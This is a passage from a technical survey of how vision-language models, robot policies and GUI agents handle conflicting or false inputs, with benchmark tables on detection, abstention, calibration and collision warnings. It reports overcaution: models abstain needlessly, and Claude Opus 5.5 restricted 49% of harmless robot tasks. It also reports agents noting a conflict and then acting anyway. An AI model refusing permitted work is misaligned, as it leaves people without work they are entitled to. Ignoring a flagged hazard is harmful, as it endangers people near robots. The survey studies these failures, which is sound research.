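On 456 items from six kinds of task, the decision models rejected 86.5% of the false descriptions when asked about them alone, but gave wrong answers on 26.4% of the tasks that included them. About 70% of those errors came on items where the model had rejected the description, so misreading can explain only a minority of them. But the models would probably have made many of the same mistakes without the false descriptions, which lowered accuracy by only 14.6 percentage points in the full set of tests.

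The researchers also counted how often adding the false description changed a correct judgement to match it. This happened in 23% of cases when models judged robot task success, 43% when they looked for defects in manufactured parts, and 8% when they identified types of document. A robot with this weakness might move on before finishing a job because it received a false message that the job was done.

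Telling models that the added information was unverified and that they should answer from the images reduced errors from 26.4% to 20.0%. Errors fell from 21.5% to 14.7% where a model had rejected the false description on its own, but barely changed, from 55.0% to 52.4%, where it had accepted the description. This makes sense, because an instruction to trust the image can't help a model that has misread the image.

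Decision models can't flag a conflict because their list of possible answers doesn't include "the sources disagree." A model that rejects a description when asked about it may never have checked it during the task. Conflict may not have caused some of the errors, since even true descriptions made five of the eight models less accurate, one of them by 19 points.

### Pointing out a faulty premise

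A model that can write freely can object to a faulty question. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, measured how often ten models did so. They took maths problems with images, had GPT-4o plant errors in the text, and had people check the results. One question refers to "only four rings" when the image shows eight. The researchers made 300 questions for each of seven kinds of error and asked each one with and without an instruction to check the premise for errors.

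The table shows how often six of the models identified the planted error. The last two columns cover the questions the researchers classed as conflicts between text and image.

| Model | All errors, unprompted | All errors, told to check | Text-image errors, unprompted | Text-image errors, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 58% | 16% | 46% |
| Grok 3 | 15% | 58% | 13% | 51% |
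| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 39% | 3% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 19% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 55% | 3% | 52% |
| InternVL3-38B | 4% | 27% | 2% | 24% |

GPT-4o found about half of the errors when told to look for them, but pointed out only one in 20 without that instruction. So when it doesn't mention an error, that is poor evidence that the input is sound. Even with the instruction, no model found more than 58% of the errors overall. Flawed reasoning steps were the easiest to detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out 51% of them without being told to look, and GPT-4o found 84% when told to.

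The text-image figures are only approximate, because Yang and colleagues define that class loosely. It includes questions that give a square a "radius", which a reader could reject without the image, and questions whose text states two conditions that can't both hold. A model scored only if it identified the planted error, so a vague objection didn't count. But every question was faulty, so the study can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to object to a sound one.

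### When noticing doesn't improve the answer

Li, Liu and colleagues used their photographs with false street signs to test whether models answer better when they notice a conflict. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini to list what the scenery and the writing each suggested, judge whether the two conflicted, and then guess the location. They repeated the test with a defensive prompt that warned about conflicts. The location score runs from 0 to 100.

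| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, defensive prompt | GPT-4o mini, basic prompt | GPT-4o mini, defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts identified | 14.2% | 49.0% | 32.8% | 19.3% |
| Location score | 38.3 | 37.3 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Median error | 559 km | 707 km | 4,281 km | 3,568 km |

With the defensive prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified more than three times as many conflicts but located the photographs slightly less accurately. GPT-4o mini identified fewer conflicts but located the photographs slightly more accurately.

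A model can list contradictory evidence and still report no conflict. In a photograph from Virginia, the researchers had changed two signs to read "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors". Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly noted that the buildings looked suburban American, that traffic drove on the right, and that the signs pointed to Sydney and India. But it reported no conflict, said it trusted the text, and guessed Sydney, almost 16,000 km away. With the defensive prompt, it reported the conflict, relied on the scenery, and guessed a location 5.5 km from the correct one.

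The average didn't improve as this example did, partly because detecting a disagreement doesn't reveal which source is wrong. A consistency gate with two sensors has the same limitation. The possible gain was also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43 in the main experiment with the chosen signs removed, so ignoring every false sign would probably have added only about five points.

A warning can also make a model too suspicious. On Chinese street views, the defensive prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate from 11% to 59% but lowered its location score from 28 to 20. On street views from other countries, detection rose from 14% to 48% and the location score rose from 46 to 51. The score may have fallen on the Chinese scenes because the model stopped using genuine signs that the researchers had left in them, but they didn't test this.

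The detection rate also depends heavily on the wording of the question. In another test, Li, Liu and colleagues asked the models only for the visual cues, the textual cues and a verdict of "consistent" or "conflict". Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 35% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini 14%, whereas GPT-4o mini had recognised more under the basic prompt. Engineers therefore have to measure detection with the exact prompt the robot will use. Neither test included consistent images in the detection score, so a model that always reported a conflict would have scored 100%.

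### When a model should decline to answer

An experiment can measure needless caution as well as missed conflicts only if it includes cases where the inputs agree. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with a video, a sound and a written passage about the same subject, such as a barking dog, then replaces one, two or all three with material about other subjects. Including the unaltered set, this gives eight combinations for each of 255 questions. Each combination has one version with real recordings and another with AI-generated ones, for a total of 4,080 items.

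Each question requires the model to recognise the subject and recall a fact about it. The model can choose the correct answer, one of three answers that would be right for other subjects, or abstain. People could identify the subject from any one channel more than 93% of the time, so the channels start out about equally informative. Human annotators decided for each item whether the evidence supported an answer.

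The table shows how often seven of the ten models abstained on the AI-generated version when the prompt didn't ask them to reason step by step, though Qwen3-Omni Thinking writes out its reasoning anyway:

| | No channel replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 8% | 18% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 15% | 31% | 70% |
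| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 4% | 11% | 29% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 2% | 6% | 23% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1% | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0% | 3% | 5% | 15% |

When all three channels had unrelated subjects, models still answered in 19 to 85% of cases. When two channels were replaced, they abstained in 5 to 44% of cases, although the annotators thought almost all such cases could be answered. The models that caught the most contradictions generally also abstained needlessly most often. GPT-4o mini's results aren't fully comparable because it received a written description of each sound instead of the sound itself.

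The missed abstentions are clearly failures, but the needless ones are less clearly so when two channels have changed. The video might show a horse and the sound might be a bell, while only the passage is still about a dog. The annotators could probably still choose an answer because the options seldom included one that fitted the horse or the bell. A robot has no such list of options, so stopping would be sensible if three of its sensors indicated three different things.

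The list of options also reminds the model that it can abstain. Al Nazi and colleagues repeated the test without options on the two Qwen3-Omni models and had two other language models judge the answers. With all three channels replaced, the Qwen models responded appropriately only 8 to 22% of the time, compared with 57 to 72% when they could choose an abstention option. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between unprompted and prompted detection. A robot's software could narrow the gap by always offering "the sources disagree" as a possible output.

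Some missed abstentions also involve false agreement. In one item about cats, the researchers replaced all three channels, so none showed a cat. The passage came from *Black Beauty*, a novel about a horse. MiniCPM-o 2.6 reasoned that being born on a farm and living in various conditions "aligns with the life of a cat", and answered on that basis. The idea of a cat may have come from the wording of the question or its options. An invented link like this is dangerous near a safety limit because the answer looks ordinary and hides the contradiction.

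### Confidence and the cost of false alarms

A robot could also use its model's confidence to decide when to stop, but only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. When all three channels were replaced, Gemini 2.5's average confidence was 97%, but 40% of its responses were wrong. A robot that treated this confidence as a 3% chance of error would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 13.

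Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Across all the conditions in the AI-generated version, the error ranged from 12 to 24 percentage points for the eight models whose confidence Al Nazi and colleagues could measure. They calculated confidence differently for different models, so small differences in error between models mean little.

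A change in confidence isn't a reliable sign of conflicting evidence either. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, a false description that didn't change a decision model's answer still shifted that answer's probability by 9.0 percentage points on average. True descriptions shifted it by 6.6 points and irrelevant text by about 5. A threshold low enough to catch most contradictions would therefore also flag a lot of harmless text.

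How many false alarms a robot should tolerate depends on how often its inputs conflict. Suppose one input in 100 is as contradictory as those with all three channels replaced, and the rest are consistent. Suppose also that every missed contradiction causes a collision, which is again 100 times as bad as a needless stop. At the rates in the table above, Gemini 2.0's errors would then do as much harm as 26 needless stops per 100 inputs, and Gemini 2.5's as much as 42. A model that flagged every input would cause 99 needless stops, and one that never flagged anything would cause one collision, which is as bad as 100 needless stops.

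Gemini 2.0 does better here because it catches more contradictions. But Gemini 2.5 is better if fewer than about one input in 350 is contradictory, because it raises fewer false alarms. Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate is enough on its own to judge which model is safer. This calculation also doesn't account for the fact that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore or disable a warning.

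### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning in writing before answering can help a model compare its sources, but can also lead it to explain away a contradiction. Al Nazi and colleagues asked the same ten models to reason step by step. On the AI-generated version, this brought eight models' abstention rates closer to the human rates, but by no more than 1.6 percentage points on the researchers' measure.

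That measure counts needless and missed abstentions equally, which hides a trade-off. When Gemini 2.0 reasoned in writing, its abstention rate fell from 44% to 24% with two channels replaced, which counts as an improvement, but it also fell from 81% to 51% with all three replaced. If each number of replaced channels is equally common, written reasoning is worthwhile only if a missed abstention is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless one. For a robot facing a collision, the version without written reasoning is clearly better. Six of the ten models abstained less often on wholly contradictory inputs when asked to reason. Qwen3-Omni Thinking's rate rose from 61% to 69%, but it also abstained needlessly more often.

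Asking for reasoning also made several models look more certain. Both Qwen3-Omni models then had an average confidence of 100% whether none or all of the channels had changed. This may be partly due to how confidence was measured. Once a model has written out its conclusion, the matching option is almost certain to come next, so that option's probability mostly reflects the model's consistency with its own text. On the AI-generated version, calibration error grew for five models and shrank for three.

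The written reasoning sometimes mentions conflicting evidence and then ignores it, or leaves it out entirely. In one item, the video and sound were of a gun, but the passage had been replaced with one about Egyptian religion. GPT-4o mini mentioned a sharp sound like a gunshot, then based its answer entirely on the passage. In another item, the passage described bells while the other channels presented a car. When asked where people first developed the car, Gemini 2.5 didn't mention the car in its reasoning and answered as if the question were about bell foundries in Italy.

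These examples look like rationalisation, but they don't show whether the reasoning led to the answer or justified one the model had already reached. Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning partway through, for instance by adding that the sources disagree, and checking whether the answer changes.

Asking models to list the evidence before answering also had mixed results. In their main street-sign experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues asked models for coordinates without any reasoning. With false signs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 37 and GPT-4o mini scored 20. When the models had to list the evidence first, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose slightly to 38 and GPT-4o mini's fell to 15.

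None of these experiments measures how often the strongest models available in December 2026 report a conflict unprompted. *MM-SystemOneBias* used Claude Sonnet 5.5 only to screen the test material, keeping a pair of descriptions if the model judged that the image supported the true one and contradicted the false one. Of 2,888 pairs, 1,863 passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can therefore recognise many such contradictions when asked, but GPT-4o's results show that this ability is weak evidence that a model will report them unprompted.

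Longer reasoning also seems to help little when an input conflicts with what a model learned in training. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that vision-language models tend to use new information about things named in text, but fall back on what they had already learned about things shown in images. They link this to the longer time a model needs to process something shown in an image, which prevents it from suppressing its usual recall of learned facts. Step-by-step reasoning didn't appear to close the gap, but giving the models more visual information had some effect. If the same holds for obstacles, a robot might gain more from taking another picture than from reasoning longer about the first.

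## What agents do when they must act

A moving robot constantly takes new pictures, but its own actions determine what they show. If it drives towards a pallet that its model has missed, the next image may show the pallet more clearly, or it may show only a patch of wood because the robot is already too close. Unlike a wrong answer about a photograph, a wrong movement changes the next image, and it can put the robot in a position that never came up in training, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

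An agent that moves instead of writing also loses the easiest way to report a conflict. A VLM can write that the image and the message disagree, but most VLAs output only numbers, such as how far to move the hand and whether to close the gripper. The closest these models can come to reporting a conflict is to slow down, stop or do something else.

### Recognising a collision

A robot has to recognise how close it is to a safety limit before it can stay within it. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this ability with TouchSafeBench, a set of short clips from simulated homes in which a robot follows a person or works beside one. The model sees images from three moments in each clip. In one task, it judges whether the robot is safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it predicts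 whether either kind of collision will happen within about a second. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgement. The images in each clip all show the same event, so the benchmark tests how well models perceive clearance, not how they handle conflicting evidence.

The table gives results for colour images from two cameras (one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head) and from four (the same two plus two external views). The F1 score for each class combines the share of the model's answers for that class that are right with the share of real events it finds. Random guessing would average about 33 across the three classes. The false alarm columns show how often a model warned of a collision in near misses, where the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person without a collision.

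| | Current state, 2 cameras | Current state, 4 cameras | Early warning, 2 cameras | Early warning, 4 cameras | False alarms, 2 cameras | False alarms, 4 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 56.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 77% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 64% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 34% | 34% |
| Human expert | 58.3 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 75.3 | 47% | 22% |

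Contact with walls and furniture was the hardest to recognise. Averaged over all models and input types, the models identified 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. For collisions about to happen, they identified 57% and 34%.

About half of the wrong answers before a collision with the surroundings warned of hitting the person instead, so a robot that stopped at any warning would have stopped before roughly 68% of these collisions. But it would also have stopped in 56% of near misses and in 61% of the clips that Wang and colleagues considered easy to recognise as safe. If the robot had a 1% chance of hitting the surroundings and would otherwise have a near miss, a warning would raise that chance to only about 1.2%.

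Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for spatial reasoning in robotics, raised far fewer false alarms but did not score better overall. When it received only a map of the robot's and the person's paths, its false alarms fell to 6%, but its F1 score for imminent collisions with the surroundings was just 8.5.

Some of the weakness comes from missing evidence. With two cameras, the human expert was no better than GPT-5.5 at identifying the robot's current contact with its surroundings (F1 scores of 34 and 35), because no camera covered the whole robot and light contact left no visible trace. With four cameras, the expert's score rose to 60 and GPT-5.5's only to 43. The expert always did the two-camera clips first, so practice may explain part of the expert's improvement.

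### Why depth images didn't solve the problem

Wang and colleagues compared nine kinds of visual input, including exact depth from the simulator and depth estimated by another model. Adding exact depth to the colour images barely changed GPT-5.5's score for the current state, from 50.9 to 51.4, even though clearance is a distance and a depth image records a distance for every pixel. Using depth alone lowered the score to 38.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's early warning score was 48.0 with colour images and 51.2 with depth shown in false colours, a difference within the uncertainty of the test.

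The likely reason is that a depth image gives distances from the camera, while the limit concerns distances from the robot's body. Suppose the arm camera is 0.4 m in front of the body. A wall 0.5 m from the camera is then 0.9 m from the body, while a table leg beside the body doesn't appear in the image. To calculate the clearance, a model needs the camera's position on the robot and how far the body extends around it. The prompt described the robot's footprint and the camera's position in words, but none of the inputs connected the depth values to the robot's shape.

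The models' written reasoning shows the same difficulty. In one clip of a collision, a wall filled the arm camera's image, but the model discounted it because the robot's body was behind the camera. In other clips, the model would count something as contact only if it could see surfaces overlap or deform, which these cameras couldn't show.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 100 clips of a real mobile robot among walking people. Nobody touched the robot, so GPT-5.5 had to judge safety by whether the robot came within 1.0 m of a person. It judged the current situation correctly 52% of the time, no better than chance, and was right in 66% of the early warning clips. In 49 of the 50 clips for each task, its answer followed from applying the rule to its own estimates of distance and movement. But those estimates correlated only weakly with the measured values, at 0.24 and 0.44, where 1 would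 be a perfect correlation.

### Which channels robot policies use

Many robot policies receive proprioception (the robot's own state) as well as camera images. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLAs under eleven kinds of hardware fault on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. One fault adds random errors to the hand position and orientation that the policy receives but leaves the images correct, so the two inputs conflict. This resembles a conflict between physical sensors more closely than experiments with captions do, although both sensors are simulated.

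The eight policies that ran on every group of tasks succeeded 93.1% of the time when the reported position was typically off by about 1 cm and 2°, and 93.2% of the time without errors. But the errors couldn't affect two of these policies, NORA and MolmoAct, because they never pass the reported position to their networks. The ninth policy, LingBot-VA, doesn't use the position either.

The researchers tested whether the other policies used the position reports by comparing each policy's first action with and without the errors, since the images are identical at that moment. π0.5's first action changed by 0.019, no more than its ordinary random variation. OpenVLA-OFT's changed by 0.023, about 7% of a typical action, with the largest errors (about 5 cm and 8°). OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97% of the time on one group of tasks when the position reports were random or frozen.

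X-VLA was the exception. Its first action changed by 0.436 with the largest errors, and its success rate fell by 20 percentage points. X-VLA commands absolute hand positions, while most of the others command movements relative to the current position, so the changes in first action aren't directly comparable. The drop in success rate is better evidence that X-VLA depends on the reported position.

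A robot whose success was unchanged in the main test may not tolerate a faulty joint sensor. A real sensor fault could affect both the policy and the arm's controller, but in that test the controller still received the true position and executed each movement properly. When Cui, Wang and colleagues gave the controller the errors instead, offsets of about 2 cm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 47%, compared with 96% when only the policy received them.

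A policy that ignores a channel can't use it to detect a fault in another, although it also can't be misled by it. Moving the scene camera by 20° around the workspace, and slightly nearer or farther away, cut the policies' average success from 93% to 45%, even though the reported hand position remained correct. The policies couldn't have located the objects from that position, so using it wouldn't have prevented every failure, but they could have used it to detect that the hand was appearing in the wrong part of the image.

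Training can make a policy use proprioception more. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 with and without the robot's state and tested them on simulated kitchen tasks. Adding the current state raised average success on 45 short tasks from 54.6% to between 55.7% and 57.7%, and only the largest gain was statistically clear. On longer tasks, a version that sent eight successive states to the part of the model that generates movements succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% for a version that sent eight copies of the current state. Both versions used the same number of state inputs, so the benefit came from information about how the robot had been moving.

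The opposite danger is that a policy relies too much on its state. Zhao and colleagues cite *ReViP*, another 2026 study, for the finding that a policy can "complete" a task based on its internal progress even though the images show that it has failed. For example, a robot might drop a cup and still make the motion of placing it on a shelf. This need not contradict the LIBERO-RIG results. Cui, Wang and colleagues corrupted the hand's position and orientation but not the gripper reading, and a closing gripper may be a stronger sign of progress than the hand's exact position.

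In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied 17 kinds of disturbance to the camera images, the instruction, the surroundings and the output movements in LIBERO. These were mostly noise and distractions, not contradictory evidence. Errors in the movements reduced success the most. Noise at 2.5% of the largest allowed value reduced π0's success rate to 52%, and noise at 5% made it fail completely. The researchers attribute this to small errors taking the robot into situations unlike its training examples, where further errors accumulate.

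Both studies also found that making a policy robust to poor images doesn't protect it from other faults. One method that removes distracting parts of the image raised success rates by an average of 4 percentage points under visual disturbances but didn't raise them under other kinds. In LIBERO-RIG, extra training on altered camera views raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a moved camera from 59% to 79% but made almost no difference when commands went in slightly the wrong direction.

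### Carrying on with an impossible task

A policy that relies mainly on images may also ignore its instruction. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed a replacement instruction when the layout of the objects already identified the task. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) studied what happens when the instruction can't be carried out. They altered LIBERO instructions to contradict themselves, name an object that isn't in the scene, describe a false spatial relation, or ask for something physically impossible.

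The 1,413 cases are divided into four levels, based on whether they have one or several steps and one or several conflicts. The levels describe how each case is built and aren't meant to rank difficulty. The published results are grouped by family. Each case has a version with an instruction to check the task first and a version without it. For every case, the researchers also ran the policy with the original, valid instruction in the same scene.

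The table shows how often eight policies completed the original task, without the instruction to check:

| Policy | Valid instruction | Contradictory instruction | Missing object | False spatial relation | Impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 81.9% | 76.4% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
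| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 78.8% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 71.5% | 60.2% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 40.1% | 49.4% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 68.6% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 12.1% | 16.5% |

The results for missing objects are the clearest evidence that the policies neglected instructions. On average, the policies completed the original task in 64% of these cases, even though the instruction no longer named all the right objects. They must have worked out the task from the scene or the rest of the sentence. Results for contradictory instructions are weaker evidence because the instruction can still contain the original request, and a policy that carries out that request has followed part of the instruction. The policies had also trained on LIBERO, where a familiar scene can reliably indicate the task.

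OpenVLA's low completion rates do not necessarily mean that it stopped when the task made no sense. Hou and colleagues looked at cases in which a policy completed the valid task but failed under the conflict, and compared how far the hand moved towards the original object in the two runs. In the failed runs, it covered on average 59 to 74% of the distance it covered in the successful ones, depending on the policy. The movements were only 13 to 37% smaller, whereas a robot that stopped immediately would have made almost none. Hou and colleagues call this failed persistence, meaning that the robot keeps pursuing a task but fails at it.

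The first 20 actions of the two runs were also similar, but this is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same position, and even a robot that hesitated would stay fairly close to the original path at first. Individual failures varied widely, and some policies may have abandoned the task in some of them.

Telling the policies to check the task and stop if they found a conflict had no consistent benefit. With this instruction, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 21 percentage points on conflicting tasks, but by 39 points on valid ones. OpenVLA's fell by 5 points on conflicting tasks and 20 on valid ones. Both policies seem to have become less able to complete tasks in general, rather than more selective. By contrast, a similar instruction helped GPT-4o find far more of the planted errors in maths problems. Training a VLM to produce movements may weaken its ability to respond to such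 instructions, but the two experiments are too different to show that.

### Agents that can stop but don't

Unlike most robot policies, agents that operate a phone through its screen can write and can choose an action that ends the task. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on instructions that contradicted themselves or the screen. In one example, the user asks the agent to press the red button when every visible button is blue. The correct response is to end the task and report the conflict.

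The table shows results for five of the models. The last four columns cover conflicts between the instruction and the screen, and "acted" means the model chose the type of action that was correct for the original, valid instruction.

| Model | Right action, valid instruction | Stopped | Acted | Stopped, told to check | Acted, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 1% | 74% | 48% | 35% |
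| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 12% | 70% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 13% | 68% | 42% | 48% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 78% | 5% | 77% | 24% | 64% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84% | 0% | 83% | 1% | 83% |

AgentCPM-GUI, a model specialised for operating screens, chose the right action most often when instructions were valid, but it almost never stopped for a conflict, even when told to check. Huang and colleagues suggest that specialised models may respond less to remedies because they are trained to predict executable actions. GPT-5 improved greatly when told to check, so it could recognise many of these conflicts but didn't do so by default.

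Some agents acted without checking whether the instruction made sense. Others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway. For example, a warehouse robot's language model could write that a pallet might be blocking the aisle and still send the command to drive. Many tests of VLMs would count that text as a flag, but it wouldn't prevent a collision unless it triggered the brakes.

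Most of these tests used a single screenshot. In a small test of 50 longer tasks, the conflict appeared only after several steps, for example when the agent reached the right page and found that the item wasn't there. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of these tasks correctly, and 12% with the instruction to check. When the conflict appears, the agent has already taken steps that seemed to make sense. A robot that has driven most of the way down an aisle is in a similar position.

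### Choosing a safe response

Stopping isn't always the best response to danger. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed sixteen models pictures of robots at work and asked them whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed under constraints, recover from a failure, or hand over to a person. The last two options applied only to sequences of images. The pictures came from AI-generated videos and no robot carried out the models' choices, so the benchmark tests stated decisions rather than behaviour. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the hazard and proposed a suitable next action.

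Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56% of decisions correct for single images and 62% for sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% and 57%. Even when the models correctly identified the hazard in a sequence and the need for constraints, GPT-6 Astra's plans were inadequate in 27% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5's in 20%. The standard was lenient, because a plan had to include only half of the necessary constraints. For example, a plan that kept a robot's arm away from a person but not from a hot pan could pass.

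The best models were often too cautious. With single images, Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49% of harmless tasks, but let only 4.6% of tasks that needed a safeguard go ahead without one. If a missing safeguard is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, missing safeguards still do more harm overall unless harmless tasks are more than about nine times as common as tasks that need a safeguard. Other models were not cautious enough. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover by itself in 85% of the cases that required a person.

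A single score also doesn't show which input the model used. GPT-5.6 Sol made the right decision for 50% of single images when it had both the picture and the instruction, 32% with only the instruction, and 13% with only the picture. Many of its correct answers may therefore have depended little on what the robot's camera showed. For sequences, it did better with only the pictures (31%) than with only the instruction (22%).

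These results provide little evidence about how models handle hidden obstacles, because the researchers rejected pictures in which something blocked the view of a key object. The main scores also combine all kinds of hazard, so they don't measure how well a model judges clearance.

### Time spent too close to a limit

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures clearance directly while simulated robot arms carry out tasks. Its safety score for a spatial limit is the actual clearance minus the minimum allowed. A negative score is a violation, and a small positive score puts the robot in a warning zone. For the mobile robot with a 1.0 m limit, a warning zone of 0.3 m would cover clearances from 1.0 to 1.3 m. The benchmark adds up a penalty for each moment in the warning zone, which increases as the robot nears the limit.

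Their 66 scenarios also include limits on force, heat, the distance between two arms and the order of actions. The table divides the attempts of four policies according to whether they completed the task and whether they violated any limit:

| Policy | Success, no violation | Success, violation | Failure, no violation | Failure, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
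| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT, the less capable policy, violated a limit in 49% of attempts, compared with 21% for OpenVLA-OFT. In the scenarios with spatial limits, ACT completed the task without a violation 16% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 39%. Only the scenarios with hot or electrically live areas were harder for either policy.

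Counting violations doesn't capture all of the risk. In one attempt to lift a pot, the robot completed the task and crossed the spatial limit only briefly, but it spent about 60% of the time in the warning zone or beyond the limit. If its position estimate had been slightly wrong, or someone had moved an object, the brief violation could have become a collision.

Lyu and colleagues also altered the images in ten of the scenarios, starting with lighting and then adding changes in appearance, viewpoint and visibility. The cost metric rose noticeably before the rate of safe success collapsed, so a robot can run a much higher risk while still appearing to work. Because each change was added to the earlier ones, the results don't isolate the effect of hiding an obstacle.

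Neither ForesightSafety-VLA nor LIBERO-RIG shows how a conflict between sensors affects clearance. ForesightSafety-VLA measures clearance but doesn't deliberately make sensors disagree. LIBERO-RIG creates the conflict but counts only completed tasks, so an arm that scraped past an obstacle and still put the bowl on the plate would count as a success. Researchers could combine the two by corrupting the reported hand position and recording how close the arm comes to each limit. They would also need to corrupt the images while keeping the position report correct, because a policy that ignores the report would do well in the first test without resolving any conflict.

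## Methods for handling conflict safely

A policy that ignores one of its sensors can't fall back on it when another fails. One remedy during training is to remove the input the policy relies on most, so that it has to learn from the others. Other methods adjust the policy's inputs or outputs while the robot is running, or put a separate filter between the policy and the motors. Researchers have tested most of these methods on missing or damaged inputs, but few on inputs that contradict each other.

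### Training on missing, damaged and swapped inputs

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper and pulling out a plug. The policy received camera images, an instruction and the motor currents, which change when the robot touches something. At each training step, the software used attention weights to estimate which input the policy depended on most, then blanked that input in up to 60% of the examples in the next step. Training also rewarded the policy for spreading its attention evenly.

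The researchers then tested the robot with a 10% chance of losing all its cameras each time it planned a short series of movements. A policy with ordinary training completed 14 of 30 trials with working cameras but 2 of 30 with these interruptions. The new policy completed 15 of 30 in both conditions. With working cameras, it failed to close the zipper in all five attempts, whereas the ordinary policy closed it three times. The difference could be due to chance with so few attempts, but relying less on vision might also make precise grasping harder.

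Blanking a random input worked much worse. The policy trained this way completed 4 of 30 trials even with working cameras, and it finished training with 95% of its attention on vision. Shikada and colleagues note that its training also lacked the reward for even attention, so the choice of input may not fully explain the difference. The reward had already made the other policy's attention nearly even before any blanking began.

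Handling damaged images requires judging each camera moment by moment, because a camera can be essential at one point in a task and useless at the next. In *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026) score each camera in each frame by how much of its image shows the objects in the task, relative to the camera that shows the most. If a camera scores below 0.2, training penalises the policy for changing its action when noise covers part of that camera's image. If a camera scores above 0.5, training applies the same penalty when noise covers parts of all the other cameras' images. The method needs labels for the objects in the training images and two extra runs of the policy per training step, but it adds no computation at run time.

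On a real two-armed robot with three cameras, average success over four tasks rose from 52.5% to 90% with an uninformative camera corrupted, and from 30% to 85% with an unfamiliar object in view. The gains were smaller in simulation, where success on 36 manipulation skills rose from 12.5% to 16.4% with intact images and from 2.8% to 6.1% with only one useful camera intact. Random blanking again hurt performance, lowering success with intact images to 7.5%.

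This method could be dangerous near a safety limit because the score counts only objects that belong to the task. If a camera shows a person's hand but none of those objects, the camera's score is low, and the policy is trained not to react to that camera's images. The unfamiliar objects in these tests were distractions, but elsewhere one of them could be an obstacle. The method also doesn't specify which action to take when two useful cameras support different ones, since it trains the policy to act on either camera alone.

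Neither kind of training prepares a policy for a sensor that seems to work but gives a wrong reading. A blank image is easy to recognise, so the policy can learn to use its other inputs whenever it gets one. But when a camera fails to show a glass door, its image looks like any other image of an empty aisle, so the policy has no cue to switch. In the weighted average, a missing camera has zero reliability, while a wrong one keeps its usual reliability and can move the estimate past the limit.

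*Seeing What Should Be Heard* tested the difference on a model derived from Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers took pairs of clips with the same question but different answers, such as "Is there a cello sound?" for one clip of a cello and one of a trumpet. They combined each picture with each sound, making two original clips and two swapped ones, and labelled all four by the sound. Each picture appeared once with "yes" and once with "no", so the model couldn't learn to answer from the picture. For questions about the picture, the labels followed the picture instead. Training took about four hours on four GPUs.

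The table shows how models answered questions about sound in 510 new conflicts after different kinds of training:

| Training examples | Followed the sound | Followed the picture | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
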